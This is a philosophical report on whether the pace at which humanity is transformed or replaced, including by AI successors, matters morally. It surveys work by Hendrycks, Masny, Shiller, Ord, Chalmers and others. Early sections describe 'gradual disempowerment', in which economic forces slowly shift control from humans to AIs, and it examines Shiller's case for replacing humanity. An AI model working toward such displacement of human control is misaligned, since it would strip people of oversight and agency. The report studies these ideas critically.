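# Does It Matter Morally How Fast Humanity Is Transformed or Replaced?

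## What the question about speed asks

Most writing on the ethics of humanity's long-term future is about outcomes, such as whether humanity survives, what it becomes, and whether its successors live well. A narrower question is whether the pace of change matters too. People might alter themselves beyond recognition, or give way to artificial beings, within a decade or over several centuries, and the outcome might be the same either way. Some philosophers hold that the speed would then make no moral difference. Others think a slower change would be better, though they give quite different reasons, and there are also some reasons to favour a faster one.

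The *transition* is the period from the first large changes to humanity to the final state, the *endpoint*. In a *transformation*, existing people or their descendants change, for example through genetic enhancement, merger with machines, or *uploading*, which means copying the workings of a person's brain to run their mind on a computer. In a *replacement*, humans cease to exist and beings who are not continuous with them take their place. A *successor* is any being, human-derived or artificial, that holds humanity's place afterwards. Transformation and replacement can be hard to tell apart. Uploading everyone and discarding the bodies would look like a transformation from outside, but it would be a replacement if each upload were only a good likeness of the original person and not still the same person.

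Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways and have not agreed on a meaning. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that if successors count as human, *Homo sapiens* could vanish for good without "human extinction" having happened. So two people who both say they oppose human extinction can want opposite things. The safest approach is to use "human" to mean a member of *Homo sapiens* and to argue about the successors separately.

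All this was once only a subject for thought experiments, but Dan Hendrycks's paper *Eigenism* (June 2026) calls the exchange of human civilisation for a vast population of AIs "a real possibility". Digital minds may be cheaper to run than people, faster to multiply and easier to keep happy, and Hendrycks adds that replacement could happen without violence, as economic forces gradually reduce human influence. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher David Duvenaud describes a similar process, which he calls "gradual disempowerment", and compares it to the way absolute monarchs became figureheads. Torres, in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (July 2026), writes that many people are growing used to the push to digitise the world, including humanity. All three are arguing a case, and their warnings are not estimates of how likely replacement is. The question about speed remains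 even if they overrate the danger.

### The Short Case and the Long Case

Two hypothetical cases separate the question about speed from the violence usually associated with replacement. In both, artificial successors become the only inhabitants of the Earth, but nobody kills anyone or uploads their mind. The successors' lives go as well as human lives and matter as much morally.

In the Short Case, human births fall to zero over ten years, while people hand their courts, schools, companies and governments to the successors. In the Long Case, both changes take three hundred years.

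Even the Short Case lasts longer than a decade, because the last child born still has a life to live. If that child lives to a hundred, the dates are as follows.

| | Short Case | Long Case |
|---|---|---|
| Last human birth | Year 10 | Year 300 |
| Successors run all institutions | Year 10 | Year 300 |
| Last human dies | Year 110 | Year 400 |

So the handover takes thirty times as long in the Long Case, but the whole transition takes less than four times as long. Anyone who says humanity will be replaced within ten years must mean that humans will be killed or uploaded, or that they will only lose control and some will remain alive for about a century afterwards. Longer lifespans would lengthen both transitions and further shrink the proportional difference.

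The two histories would be very different to live through. Someone who is thirty when the Short Case begins sees the entire handover by the age of forty. Before that person turns sixty, there are no children anywhere, and in year 60 the youngest human is fifty. Nobody lives through the whole of the Long Case, which spans ten generations or more. A woman born in its hundredth year lives among successors all her life and dies with perhaps a third of the handover still to come.

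If births fall steadily from the same level in both cases, the Long Case contains thirty times as many further human births, so someone might prefer it only because of the extra people. To rule out that reason, suppose that successors fill every place humans leave, so that on any given date both worlds hold the same number of equally good lives. The two cases then differ only in the mix of humans and successors along the way and how fast it shifts. The comparison leaves open whether births end through free choice, social pressure or law, although this matters a great deal on some moral views.

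### Three meanings of "slow"

The Long Case is slower than the Short Case in *duration*, meaning it takes more time from beginning to end. A transition can also be slow in the sense of having a later *start date*. A Short Case that begins in 2236 instead of 2036 is slower in this second sense, but it is just as abrupt for the people who live through it.

Transitions also differ in the size of their steps. Imagine a Long Case in which successors take over half the world's institutions in the first year, nothing more happens for 298 years, and everything else, including births, goes in the last year. That history is long but not at all gradual. The Short Case lasts ten years, or about 3,650 days, and if births and offices slipped away evenly over that time, no single day's change would be large enough to protest about.

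People who argue about "slowing down" often mean different things. A pause in AI development delays the start of the transformation but may not change how long it takes. People get time to adapt mainly from a longer transformation; a later start helps only if they use the wait to prepare. The *boiling-frog worry*, that people accept in small steps what they would rightly refuse all at once, is about step size. If the transformation starts later, more people die whom better medicine could have saved. The same is true if it takes longer and the medicine arrives near the end.

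Actual proposals combine these. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for many scenarios, which means reaching the capability early and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery rejects replacement by AI but accepts very gradual improvement that each generation endorses, a position that combines duration, step size and consent.

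### Speed in itself and speed through its effects

If slowness is good in itself, a slow transition is better than a fast one even when the two are equal in every other way, including the welfare and consent of those who live through them, the risks, and the endpoint. If slowness is good only for its effects, a fast transition is just as good when something else produces the same effects.

Asking what would change a person's mind can help show whether they object to speed itself or to its effects. Someone who wants three centuries because institutions need time to adjust should be content with ten years if people could rebuild the courts and schools that fast without loss. Someone who grants all of that and still objects may think that pace matters in itself, or may have another reason they haven't yet identified. People often hold both kinds of reason at once. A reader commenting on Panickssery's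 essay lists "not going too fast" and "not cutting lives short" among preferences about the journey. The first preference might be a reason against speed itself, but the second is not, because a fast transition could spare every life, as the Short Case does.

Hendrycks offers a clear example of a reason that works through effects. On this theory an agent values an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, with each being weighted by how much of the agent's own pattern (memories, values, relationships, shared history) it carries:

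$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i)\, w(i)$$

Here $w(i)$ is the wellbeing of being $i$ and $c_u(i)$ is its connectedness to the agent $u$. A community can apply the same sum to itself. New minds that enter through particular roles and form lasting relationships come to carry part of the community's pattern, while billions of interchangeable AI agents arriving at once do not. Hendrycks therefore wants new minds to join at a rate the community can assimilate. The formula doesn't reward slowness directly, since a quick method that produced the same connectedness and wellbeing would give the same sum.

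The two cases also assume that both transitions have the same endpoint, but under the formula this depends on how the successors' worth is counted. An impartial count uses only $w$, so the successors in both cases are of equal worth. On Hendrycks's count, those in the Short Case could be worth less to the community they replace, because $c$ is lower, and the two transitions would then have different endpoints.

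Some goods blur the distinction a little. Mourning and second thoughts take time by their nature. Slowness still matters here for what it allows, but no invention could make it entirely unnecessary.

The comparison also depends a good deal on whose lives count. *Person-affecting* views count only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, though Bostrom uses the term more narrowly, for the interests of existing people. *Impersonal* views also count the value of possible future lives. Most of the humans in the Long Case do not exist yet, and many of them never will if the Short Case happens instead, so a person-affecting view counts mainly the effects on people now alive. They would grow old in a world still run mostly by humans in the Long Case, and in a world run by successors in the Short Case. On an impersonal view that simply adds up welfare, the total is the same in both cases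 by stipulation.

### What the ethics of extinction implies

The ethics of extinction, which Torres calls existential ethics, distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct. Two people may agree that a pandemic that wiped out humanity would be bad, but for different reasons. One objects to the suffering and to some eight billion lives being cut short, while the other also counts the loss of all the people who would now never live. Torres calls the main positions equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views.

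On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only because of how it comes about. Speed then matters because of its effects on the people who live through the process. If they freely stop having children and live well to the end, neither case contains anything bad. It is doubtful that the Short Case could go like that. For births to stop everywhere in ten years, many people who wanted children would have to change their minds at nearly the same time, which is hard to imagine without pressure. The Long Case allows three centuries for births to decline through ordinary choices. It would also leave far fewer people to grow old with nobody younger around them. If births fall in a straight line, the final ten years of births in the Long Case produce a thirtieth as many people as those in the Short Case. But many more generations in the Long Case would live knowing that humanity is ending. If that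 knowledge is a heavy burden, an equivalence view could favour the Short Case.

*Further-loss views* add that Being Extinct is bad too, even if it comes about gently. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war removes the whole human future. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that this future could include 500 trillion people if humanity lasts another ten million years.

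Whether speed matters here depends on what is lost. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo discusses whether the reasons to prevent extinction lie only in the welfare of future lives or also in the value humanity has for its own sake. If only welfare counts, successors of equal worth make up for the loss in both cases, so speed doesn't matter. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that utilitarian arguments for delay usually need a further assumption, such as that the AIs would lack morally valuable consciousness. If humanity has value for its own sake, that value is lost in both cases, but the Long Case preserves it for 290 more years. That is about 0.003 per cent of the time at stake, using Sagan's figure of ten million years. Someone who grieves for the lost human future therefore has good reason to oppose both cases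 but, on that ground, only a slight reason to prefer the Long Case.

*Pro-extinctionist views* hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on. Most of their defenders object to killing, and some object to haste. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, allows that some further births might be justified to spare the last generation a miserable end, which he calls "phased extinction". Torres also applies the label "pro-extinctionist" to transhumanists and technologists who would welcome a successor species in place of *Homo sapiens*, a replacement that Derek Shiller defended in 2017. Many of them would reject the label because they define humanity to include the successors. For them, each year of waiting is a year without whatever improvement the successors' lives would be over ours, so the case for speed depends on the size of that improvement,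 which is zero in the Short Case and the Long Case.

### The main positions on speed

Some of these positions are compatible. A person can hold the first and still want a long transition because they think haste makes a bad endpoint more likely.

- The *endpoint view*: only, or almost only, the state a transition leads to determines how good the transition is.
- The *shape of a history*, meaning the order and pattern of its good and bad periods apart from their sum, matters morally, and speed is part of that shape.
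- Slowness is good for what it allows, such as adaptation, mourning, the repair of institutions, and care between humans and their successors.
- Slowness has *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.
- Slowness is dangerous, because small steps disarm resistance that people would be right to offer.
- Waiting is costly, because it leaves in place deaths and suffering that a quicker transition might end.
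- The preference for slowness is often *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the present state of things.
- Replacement is wrong at any speed, and a longer road to it only postpones the wrong.

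## Philosophical arguments on whether the path matters

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the order of good and bad times matters in a single life. They have written much less about whether it matters in the history of a species, and much of that work borrows from the debate about single lives.

### Two lives with the same total

David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, followed by setbacks, then success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has a counterpart of equal wellbeing in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still say the improving life is better.

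*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A life made up of five twenty-year periods at well-being levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 totals 250, and so does the same life in reverse. If the declining life ends at 12 instead of 10, it totals 252, and anyone who judges lives by adding up their well-being must call it better than the improving one.

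Fred Feldman, who judges lives by adding up pleasure, doubts the preference for lives that improve. He suspects that people tacitly assume the improving life includes extra pleasure from watching things get better, or that they admire it as they might admire a well-made plot. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, accepts that this may explain some cases, but still prefers the improving life for a loved one after deliberately holding the totals equal.

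Those who trust the preference disagree about what explains it. Michael Slote, who began the modern debate, thought that good things count for more when they come late. He compared a politician who reaches power after years of obscurity with one who has the same success young, loses it and never regains it. Velleman replies that a politician offered ten years of success, in either their thirties or their fifties, would probably not care which if they knew nothing else about how their life would go. The timing matters little until the politician learns that one decade would complete a slow rise and the other would come before a collapse.

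Frances Kamm, Temkin and others hold that improvement is good in itself, however the earlier and later periods are related. Kamm applies this even to someone who wins the lottery after a bad marriage. Franz Brentano called the general principle *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. Dorsey tests this principle and Slote's view on smaller cases. In one weekend, you enjoy a football game on Friday, drink too much, feel awful on Saturday and recover only a little by Sunday. In another, the order is reversed, so the hangover comes first and the game last. The second weekend improves, but it's hard to believe it's better. Dorsey also imagines two people who spend their whole lives on machines that stimulate pleasure. One machine's dial creeps up twice a year and the other's creeps down. The first life doesn't seem better. But these judgments rest on intuitions that not everyone shares. Joshua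 Glasgow, who defends the pattern view, accepts that even a short stretch of life goes better when it improves.

On Velleman's explanation, improvement matters when it belongs to a better story. After ten unhappy years of marriage, you might divorce and soon remarry happily, or the same marriage might mature into a happy one. You fare equally well day by day in both cases, but the bad years are wasted in the first and become the foundation of the good ones in the second. On Kauppinen's more exact account, an event's contribution to the value of a life story depends on how much it helps or hinders the person's goals, how worthwhile those goals are, and how much the person deserves the success. Dorsey likewise treats improvement over a lifetime as an imperfect sign that someone's long-term projects succeeded. John Riggins peaked as an American football player at thirty-three, while Jack McKeon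 won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies, and the timing of their success gives no reason to prefer either life.

Kauppinen's version also treats the value of a life as the sum of the values of its events, but it lets later events change what an earlier event was worth. So someone can care about the shape of a life and still judge it by a sum, as long as the value of one event can depend on other events.

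All these examples vary the order of events rather than their speed. On the story-based explanation, speed could matter too if going faster broke the link between effort and result. For example, someone who would have built a business by fifty but instead inherits it at twenty gets the same business, but it is not their achievement.

### From a life to a history

In *The Shape of History*, Masny asks whether any of these explanations works for humanity as a whole, and compares two histories of equal length. In Improvement, humanity starts in hardship, passes through mixed fortune and ends by flourishing. Decline has the same periods in reverse order. The same people could even live in both histories, equally well off but at different dates. Many people still feel that a god deciding which world to create should choose Improvement. Masny concludes that Improvement is typically better, but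 not because of its upward slope.

Masny's Independence Objection to the moral importance of the slope starts from a thought experiment by Johann Frick, in which each generation, like mayflies, lays eggs and vanishes before the next one hatches. No generation can affect another. Masny compares two versions of this world. In one, storms and earthquakes grow rarer and each generation fares better than the last. In the other, they grow more common and each generation fares worse. The first version would be better if later goods counted for more or if improvement were good in itself, but the two seem equally good to Masny.

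The Simple Pleasures Objection compares two histories of a world like ours, in which languages, art and science stay constant and only the food changes. In one history, fruit and vegetables go from bland to delicious over the generations, and in the other they go from delicious to bland. It hardly seems to matter whether the better food comes earlier or later.

The story-based explanation passes both tests, since neither world contains efforts that later generations redeem or waste. Masny rejects it on other grounds. In the history Lost Equality, people start out as equals and let that equality break down. In Found Equality, they start out unequal, and a lucky discovery of resources happens to help the worst off. Nobody learns from a mistake or sees an effort rewarded in either history, yet Found Equality seems better. The explanation also has trouble when the people who learn from a misfortune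 are not the ones who suffered it. A person may redeem their own misfortune by learning from it, but what people today have learned from centuries of racial discrimination does nothing to cancel what its victims suffered.

Masny instead builds on the view, made prominent by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, that people have a moral reason to keep certain valuable things even when a better replacement is available. Masny adds that destroying or neglecting those things is bad in itself. These things include traditions, languages, artworks, relations of equality and shared projects such as the fight against malaria. Declining histories typically contain more such destruction and neglect than improving ones. Where the amounts are equal, as in the mayfly world, the histories are equally good on this account.

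On this account, failing to keep something valuable is bad, but keeping it is not good in itself. Otherwise people would have a reason to create valuable things just to preserve them. The failure must also result from what people did or neglected to do. Keeping a practice alive rarely means keeping it unchanged. Masny quotes Samuel Scheffler's remark that "Survival is successful change", so a language can lose old words and art can take new forms without anyone having failed.

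The Industrial Revolution looks like a counterexample, because it destroyed much that people valued, yet few would undo it. Masny answers that stronger reasons can outweigh reasons to conserve. In 1820 about 84 per cent of people lived in extreme poverty, compared with less than 10 per cent now, and a gain of that size can outweigh real losses. Another difficulty is that Plateau, a history in which fortunes stay middling throughout, seems worse than Improvement, although nothing in it declines. Masny replies that people who keep medicine and art going will normally make some progress, so a long stagnation suggests that they have neglected something. This is plausible for medicine but less so for goods such as equality, which people can maintain without improving anything.

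Declines caused by bad luck are harder for Masny's account to handle. Masny holds that a decline nobody could have prevented is no worse than the matching improvement, and adds that real collapses, such as Easter Island's, owed at least as much to human choices as to circumstances, a claim that relies on Jared Diamond's disputed account of the island. Another difficult case is Decline+, a history in which everyone is better off than in Improvement even though the trend is downward. Masny's account still ranks Decline+ below Improvement if its people neglect enough of their culture. Masny accepts this as a normal consequence of caring about more than wellbeing. Readers who think that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for someone will see this as a reason to reject the account, and Masny defends its two premises only by claiming that together they explain the examples best.

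### What people pass on in the Short Case and the Long Case

Masny does not discuss replacement by AI, and the following application is this report's own. Wellbeing changes over time in the same way in the Short Case and the Long Case, so an explanation that considers only this pattern gives no reason to prefer either. On Masny's account the two can differ, because people may pass on more in one than in the other. The successors can be the recipients, since Masny allows that the culture in question may be non-human.

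Ten years, as in the Short Case, is a short time to hand over a civilisation. A court can transfer its files in an afternoon, but apprentices in many crafts need years beside someone skilled, and a small language community may have only a few elders who know the old songs. People who also had to hand over their schools, companies and governments in that decade would probably neglect much of this teaching. But the remaining humans could continue it after the handover, which would make up for some of the haste.

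In the Long Case, things are handed down many more times. Suppose that each of ten generations loses 5 per cent of what it receives. Since $0.95^{10}$ is about 0.60, roughly 40 per cent would be lost by the end. Long-lived successors in the Short Case could learn directly from people alive today, and the rushed handover would do worse only if it lost more than 40 per cent. Some of the loss in the Long Case would be the healthy change that Scheffler has in mind, but losses from slow neglect count in full. In Lost Equality, Masny supposes that equality may fade too slowly for anyone to notice, which does not make the loss any less bad.

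Some practices, such as the customs around human birth, cannot survive replacement at any speed. These customs end in both cases, about three centuries later in the slow one. Masny's account places no value on keeping a practice for its own sake, so the extra years count only for the good the customs do in that time. The account favours a slow transition where time helps people to pass things on, but it would favour a fast one if a decade of well-organised teaching worked better.

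Masny does draw one lesson about pace, using an imaginary resource called Compound X that could greatly raise living standards worldwide but will eventually run out. Humanity could use most of it now, reach high living standards quickly and then stagnate, or phase it in and improve steadily until the end. Masny favours phasing it in, and compares the case to how people now use up fossil fuels, fertile soil and a moderate climate. But this objection to the fast course depends on the decline that follows, so if humanity's successors stay at a high level permanently, the example gives no reason to slow their arrival.

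### Shiller's argument for replacement

The endpoint view is most tempting when the final state would be far better than the present one. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that artificial successors could bring about such a state.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for love.
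2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Where people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and would support better lives if they went to artificial beings.

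Shiller concludes that once artificial lives can be significantly better than human ones and use resources more efficiently, humanity should bring about its own extinction to make room for them.

The third step is the argument's main moral claim, and Shiller supports it by starting from harm. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves now by ruining the climate for later generations. But different policies lead different people to be born, so the people who suffer in the ruined climate would not have existed without the policy that ruined it. The wrong must therefore be choosing a future with less wellbeing over one with more, and Shiller sees no good way to treat that as a reason against lowering future wellbeing without also treating it as a reason for raising it.

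A critic can answer that doing harm is worse than failing to help. Shiller doubts that distinction, and points out that almost any large policy has both good and bad effects on the far future, so the good effects must be able to offset the bad ones. This argument shows that benefits to future generations count for something, but not that they count enough to justify giving up the species.

The first two steps are open to doubt as well. Shiller calls it very reasonable to think that people could never know whether they had created artificial minds, but warns that anyone who relies on this would have no objection left if the science improved. Another objection is that people could cure their own failings instead. Shiller expects new designs to be easier than repairs to old bodies, and adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. Some may think that imperfection gives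 life depth, but Shiller replies that designers could include any imperfections that prove good for their creations. Shiller also argues that if humans matter for the sake of diversity, a few small communities of them would be enough.

Shiller asks sceptics what valuable thing in humanity could not be replaced, and rejects naturalness as an ad hoc answer. Masny's premise about conservation is a better answer. If people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when something better could replace it, the superiority of the successors is not enough to justify replacing humanity. A large enough improvement can still outweigh that reason, and small human communities might partly satisfy it.

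Speed plays little part in Shiller's argument. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines either that people choose artificial children or that each human generation is much smaller than the last. The final humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. These conditions are meant to limit the harm to existing people, and a quick transition that was equally comfortable would do just as well. Slowness has no value in itself here, and it has a drawback, because each further generation of humans uses resources that could support better lives. Shiller still leaves room for delay, because he claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" and does not bar anyone from having natural children. If enough people want them, the transition could take centuries.

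### The generations in between

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, examines a similar argument about heritable genetic change and rejects it, partly because of what would happen during the transition. Rueda formulates and tests the principle behind the argument, which is that people have a duty to direct the enhancement of humans, and of their partly enhanced descendants, towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than what came before. Rueda calls this outcome extinction, but it is a transformation because *Homo sapiens* would give way to its own descendants. If posthuman lives contained twice as much wellbeing as human ones, a strictly impartial utilitarian might have a duty to end the human species for the sake of posthumans.

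Rueda's first objection follows R. M. Hare, who argued that anyone comparing possible populations must also count the unhappiness involved in getting from one to another. Many people would refuse enhancement, so humans and posthumans would probably share the world, and one group might dominate or attack the other. The programme also raises a question of fairness, because the generations in between would pay for it with money that could have relieved poverty, and an asteroid or a nuclear war might end it before any posthumans existed to benefit. Finally, posthumans might not want what their designers wanted for them. People may be no better at judging what posthumans would value than a chimpanzee would be at imagining having human abilities.

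Rueda does not compare faster and slower programmes, but these objections have conflicting implications for how long a programme should take. In a longer programme, more generations bear the burdens without reaching the goal, and there is more time for a disaster to interrupt it. But each generation also has a chance to find out whether the changes so far were welcome before making more. Utilitarians answer the objection about burdens by arguing that almost any burden along the way would be justified if posthumans enjoyed enough wellbeing for long enough. Rueda acknowledges this answer but finds it unsatisfactory.

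### How much the transition counts in a sum

Simple arithmetic shows how strong that answer is. Suppose three histories all begin at a wellbeing level of 5 and reach a final level of 8 within four decades.

| | Decade 1 | Decade 2 | Decade 3 | Decade 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow improvement | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 26 |
| Fast and smooth | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 29 |
| Fast with a shock | 5 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 22 |

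The smooth fast change comes out best because the good level arrives sooner. The fast change with a single terrible decade comes out worst. If each history continues for a million more decades at level 8, the ten million years Carl Sagan imagined for humanity, the totals become 8,000,026, 8,000,029 and 8,000,022. The best and worst still differ by 7, but that is less than a millionth of the whole.

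Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, does the same thing with a continuous curve. If $v(t)$ is the value that humanity achieves at time $t$, and $\tau$ is the moment when its future ends, the value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt$$

This method assumes that all value belongs to particular times and can be added up, so it leaves out any value that belongs to the pattern as a whole. Ord also notes that the method doesn't cover parts of morality that are not about value, such as personal freedoms.

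Someone who adds up value in this way counts a decade of the transition as much as any other decade at the same level, but the transition lasts very few decades. In the example, raising the chance of reaching the long final stretch by one in a million adds 8 to the expected total, more than the entire gap between the best transition and the worst. Raising the final level from 8 to 8.00001 adds 10. Speed therefore has a large effect on the total only if it changes how likely or how good the endpoint is, and then it can matter far more than anything that happens along the way.

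The transition matters much more on a person-affecting view. If people now alive live through only these four decades, the million later decades don't count, and the shock reduces these people's total by about a quarter.

A bonus for improvement, as Kamm's view suggests, gives slow change no advantage over fast change that goes smoothly. From one decade to the next, the slow history gains 1, 1 and 1. The smooth fast one gains 3 and then stays level. The one with the shock loses 4, gains 7 and then stays level. If a loss is exactly as bad as an equal gain is good, the bonus depends only on where a history starts and finishes, so all three score 3. If losses count double, the history with the shock scores −1 while the other two still score 3, which is a reason to avoid shocks.

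These totals also assume that every history ends on the same date. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that the value of moving faster depends on this assumption. If the end date is fixed, perhaps by the sun burning out, reaching a better level sooner means more time spent at it. In the example, the smooth fast change replaces a 6 and a 7 with two 8s, a gain of 3. But if moving faster also brings the end forward by the same two decades, perhaps because a dangerous invention arrives earlier, the 6 and the 7 are lost without replacement and the total falls by 13. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album, where the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

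Ord is writing about bringing all progress forward together, but the same reasoning applies to a transition if hurrying it also hurries its later dangers. Let $p$ be the chance that the end date is fixed. In the example, the fast and smooth change is better on average only if

$$3p - 13(1-p) > 0$$

which means that $p$ must be greater than 13/16, or about 81 per cent. The threshold falls when the final level is higher. If the final years were ten times as good as present ones, Ord calculates, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end date would be enough.

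## Thought experiments that change only the speed

In Ord's arithmetic, hurrying can also bring humanity's end forward, so the verdict depends on the end date as well as the speed. A thought experiment can remove side effects like this by changing only the speed of a transition. If people judge the fast and slow versions the same way, their judgment is based on something other than speed. If they judge them differently, either speed matters or the versions differ in some unnoticed way.

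Philosophers disagree about how far to trust such cases. W. V. Quine doubted that words like "same person" have any settled meaning in circumstances nobody has ever faced. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, answers that imaginary cases still provoke strong beliefs, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not words. He also argues that some of these beliefs are false. So a thought experiment can show that someone cares about speed without showing that they should.

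A history can speed up in two ways. In the Short Case, people live as long as usual, so more change happens within each life. In the other case, the lives speed up too, like a film on fast-forward, and nobody inside the history notices. This second case is the purer test of whether speed itself matters, because only the time on an outside clock changes.

### Chimps, llamas and a fast simulation

Panickssery's essay against replacement compares two histories. In one, chimps evolve into humans (strictly, the common ancestor of both did), and there is no particular moment when one kind of creature replaces another. In the other, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Panickssery accepts the first kind of process but not the second.

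The llamas could take just as long as the apes did, so speed can't explain the difference. Unlike the humans, the llamas aren't the chimps' descendants. They also sterilise the chimps, which most people would condemn whatever came next. To separate these two points, suppose the chimps freely stop having children because they admire the llamas. Panickssery would presumably still object, since her argument rests on a preference for her own kind, much like preferring her own family to strangers with similar traits.

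Some people told Panickssery that anyone who accepts the first history should also accept an accurate simulation of it that runs much faster. She largely agrees. If she and her family were uploads, and a computer ran their lives and their descendants' evolution very fast, she thinks it might be fine for the eventual descendants to come out and repopulate the world. The simulation would have to be free of bugs, and the uploads' lives would have to be as real as ours. Every generation would also have to live in full, because she values her children for more than the grandchildren they might produce.

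In the fast-forward test, people are uploaded and live at a million times normal speed, so six million years of descent take six years. Everyone inside would still grow up, raise children and die at what felt like the usual pace. For anyone who stayed outside, though, the change would be very abrupt, because strangers would emerge six years after the upload with six million years of change behind them.

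Panickssery is less sure about editing herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant. She thinks the answer may be yes if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. In this case one person goes through all the changes, and the generations who would have lived in between never exist.

| Case | Pace | Link to the successors | Panickssery's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimps evolve into humans | Slow | Birth | Acceptable |
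| Llamas supplant the chimps | Can be equally slow | None by birth | Unacceptable |
| Faithful simulation of descent | Very fast | Birth, inside the simulation | Perhaps fine |
| Editing oneself gene by gene | Within one life | The same person throughout | Uncertain, maybe yes |

Her verdicts vary with descent and endorsement much more than with speed. She does have a practical reason to prefer slow change. She thinks biology and evolution already provide a reliable way to improve and reflect, and that a faster method would carry too much risk of a mistake. A fast method known to be safe would remove this reason. Evolution is also an odd model of reflection, since natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not anybody would endorse it.

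Whether people endorse a change can also depend on when they are asked. One reader of the essay recalls changing so much between 2010 and 2025 that their younger self fought the changes for months, though they now fully approve of them. Requiring only approval afterwards would allow almost any successful change of values, but requiring it beforehand would block some changes that people would later be glad of.

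Another reader suggests that people differ in their "comfortable speed", and that these differences would show in their answers to questions such as how much risk pioneers may take, how much agreement a society needs before going ahead, and how far it should subsidise people who want to wait for second-generation uploading technology. Few of these questions are about speed itself. Two people could be equally comfortable with rapid change and still disagree about how much risk one may impose on the other. The reader proposes giving different regions of the universe to people with different preferences, but another commenter objects that creating separate small worlds would not settle what should replace humanity as a whole. A preference for a certain speed might also be just status quo bias, which the reversal test is meant to detect.

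### Replacing a brain faster and faster

Uploading allows a stricter test, because the speed can vary while the result stays exactly the same. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", the philosopher David Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, none of the biological brain is left. If $\text{Dave}_n$ is the person after $n$ months, the argument goes as follows.

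1. For every $n$ below 100, $\text{Dave}_{n+1}$ is the same person as $\text{Dave}_n$.
2. If that is true, $\text{Dave}_{100}$ is the same person as Dave.
3. So $\text{Dave}_{100}$ is the same person as Dave.

Step 2 follows from the rule that if $a = b$ and $b = c$, then $a = c$. Anyone who rejects step 1 has to say that replacing 1 per cent of a brain can end a person. If the surgeons replace smaller and smaller portions, the critic must eventually say that replacing a single neuron can kill. Chalmers assumes that the silicon parts preserve consciousness, which philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological would deny.

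Chalmers then speeds up the procedure. If it takes hours, Dave can stay awake throughout, and replacing a few neurons at a time does not interrupt his stream of consciousness. Chalmers regards this continuity as an extremely strong basis for saying that Dave survives. Replacement over minutes seems no different in principle. The case for survival is weaker if replacement takes seconds, because large pieces of the brain change from one moment to the next, but it is still hard to see why someone who survives when it takes minutes would die when it takes seconds. At the limit, the entire brain is replaced instantly, which many people would call death followed by the creation of a copy.

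Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that speed makes no difference. They calculate that even a procedure lasting 100 days would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, so "gradual" uploading is already fast by some standards. They also stipulate that every procedure produces the same artificial brain, atom for atom. Someone who thinks that only slow replacement preserves the person must therefore accept either that there is an exact rate at which the patient survives and the slightest increase is fatal, or that physically identical brains made at different speeds contain different proportions of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene find neither believable.

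If no interval marks a boundary between survival and death, people can survive uploading at every speed or at none, but this doesn't settle which. An optimist concludes that people can survive instant uploading because they can survive the gradual kind. A pessimist can start from the claim that instant uploading kills people and conclude that gradual uploading kills them too, without anybody noticing.

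### How a defender of gradual change can answer

The lack of a sharp boundary between two cases doesn't prove that they are alike. In each successive case of Parfit's Combined Spectrum, surgeons replace more of a person's cells, until the result is a replica of Greta Garbo at thirty. The person survives the first few cases but not the last, and Parfit thinks the question "Will it be me?" has no answer for many of the cases in between. Wiley and Koene reply to this type of argument by comparing uploading with a heap of sand. People who argue about where a heap stops being a heap already agree that a mound differs from a single grain, but people who argue about uploading speeds disagree about whether fast and slow uploading differ at all.

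A defender of gradual change therefore needs to say what the slow procedure does that the fast one does not. Chalmers thinks the best answer is that the intermediate stages help to pass on a person's identity. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, develops this answer using *immanent causation*, in which an object's own earlier states cause its later ones. On this view, new parts need time to begin functioning as part of the object. If they arrive slowly, the parts that already function in it always outnumber them and are the main cause of its later states. After an instant replacement, every part is new, and the old object plays no role in sustaining the new one.

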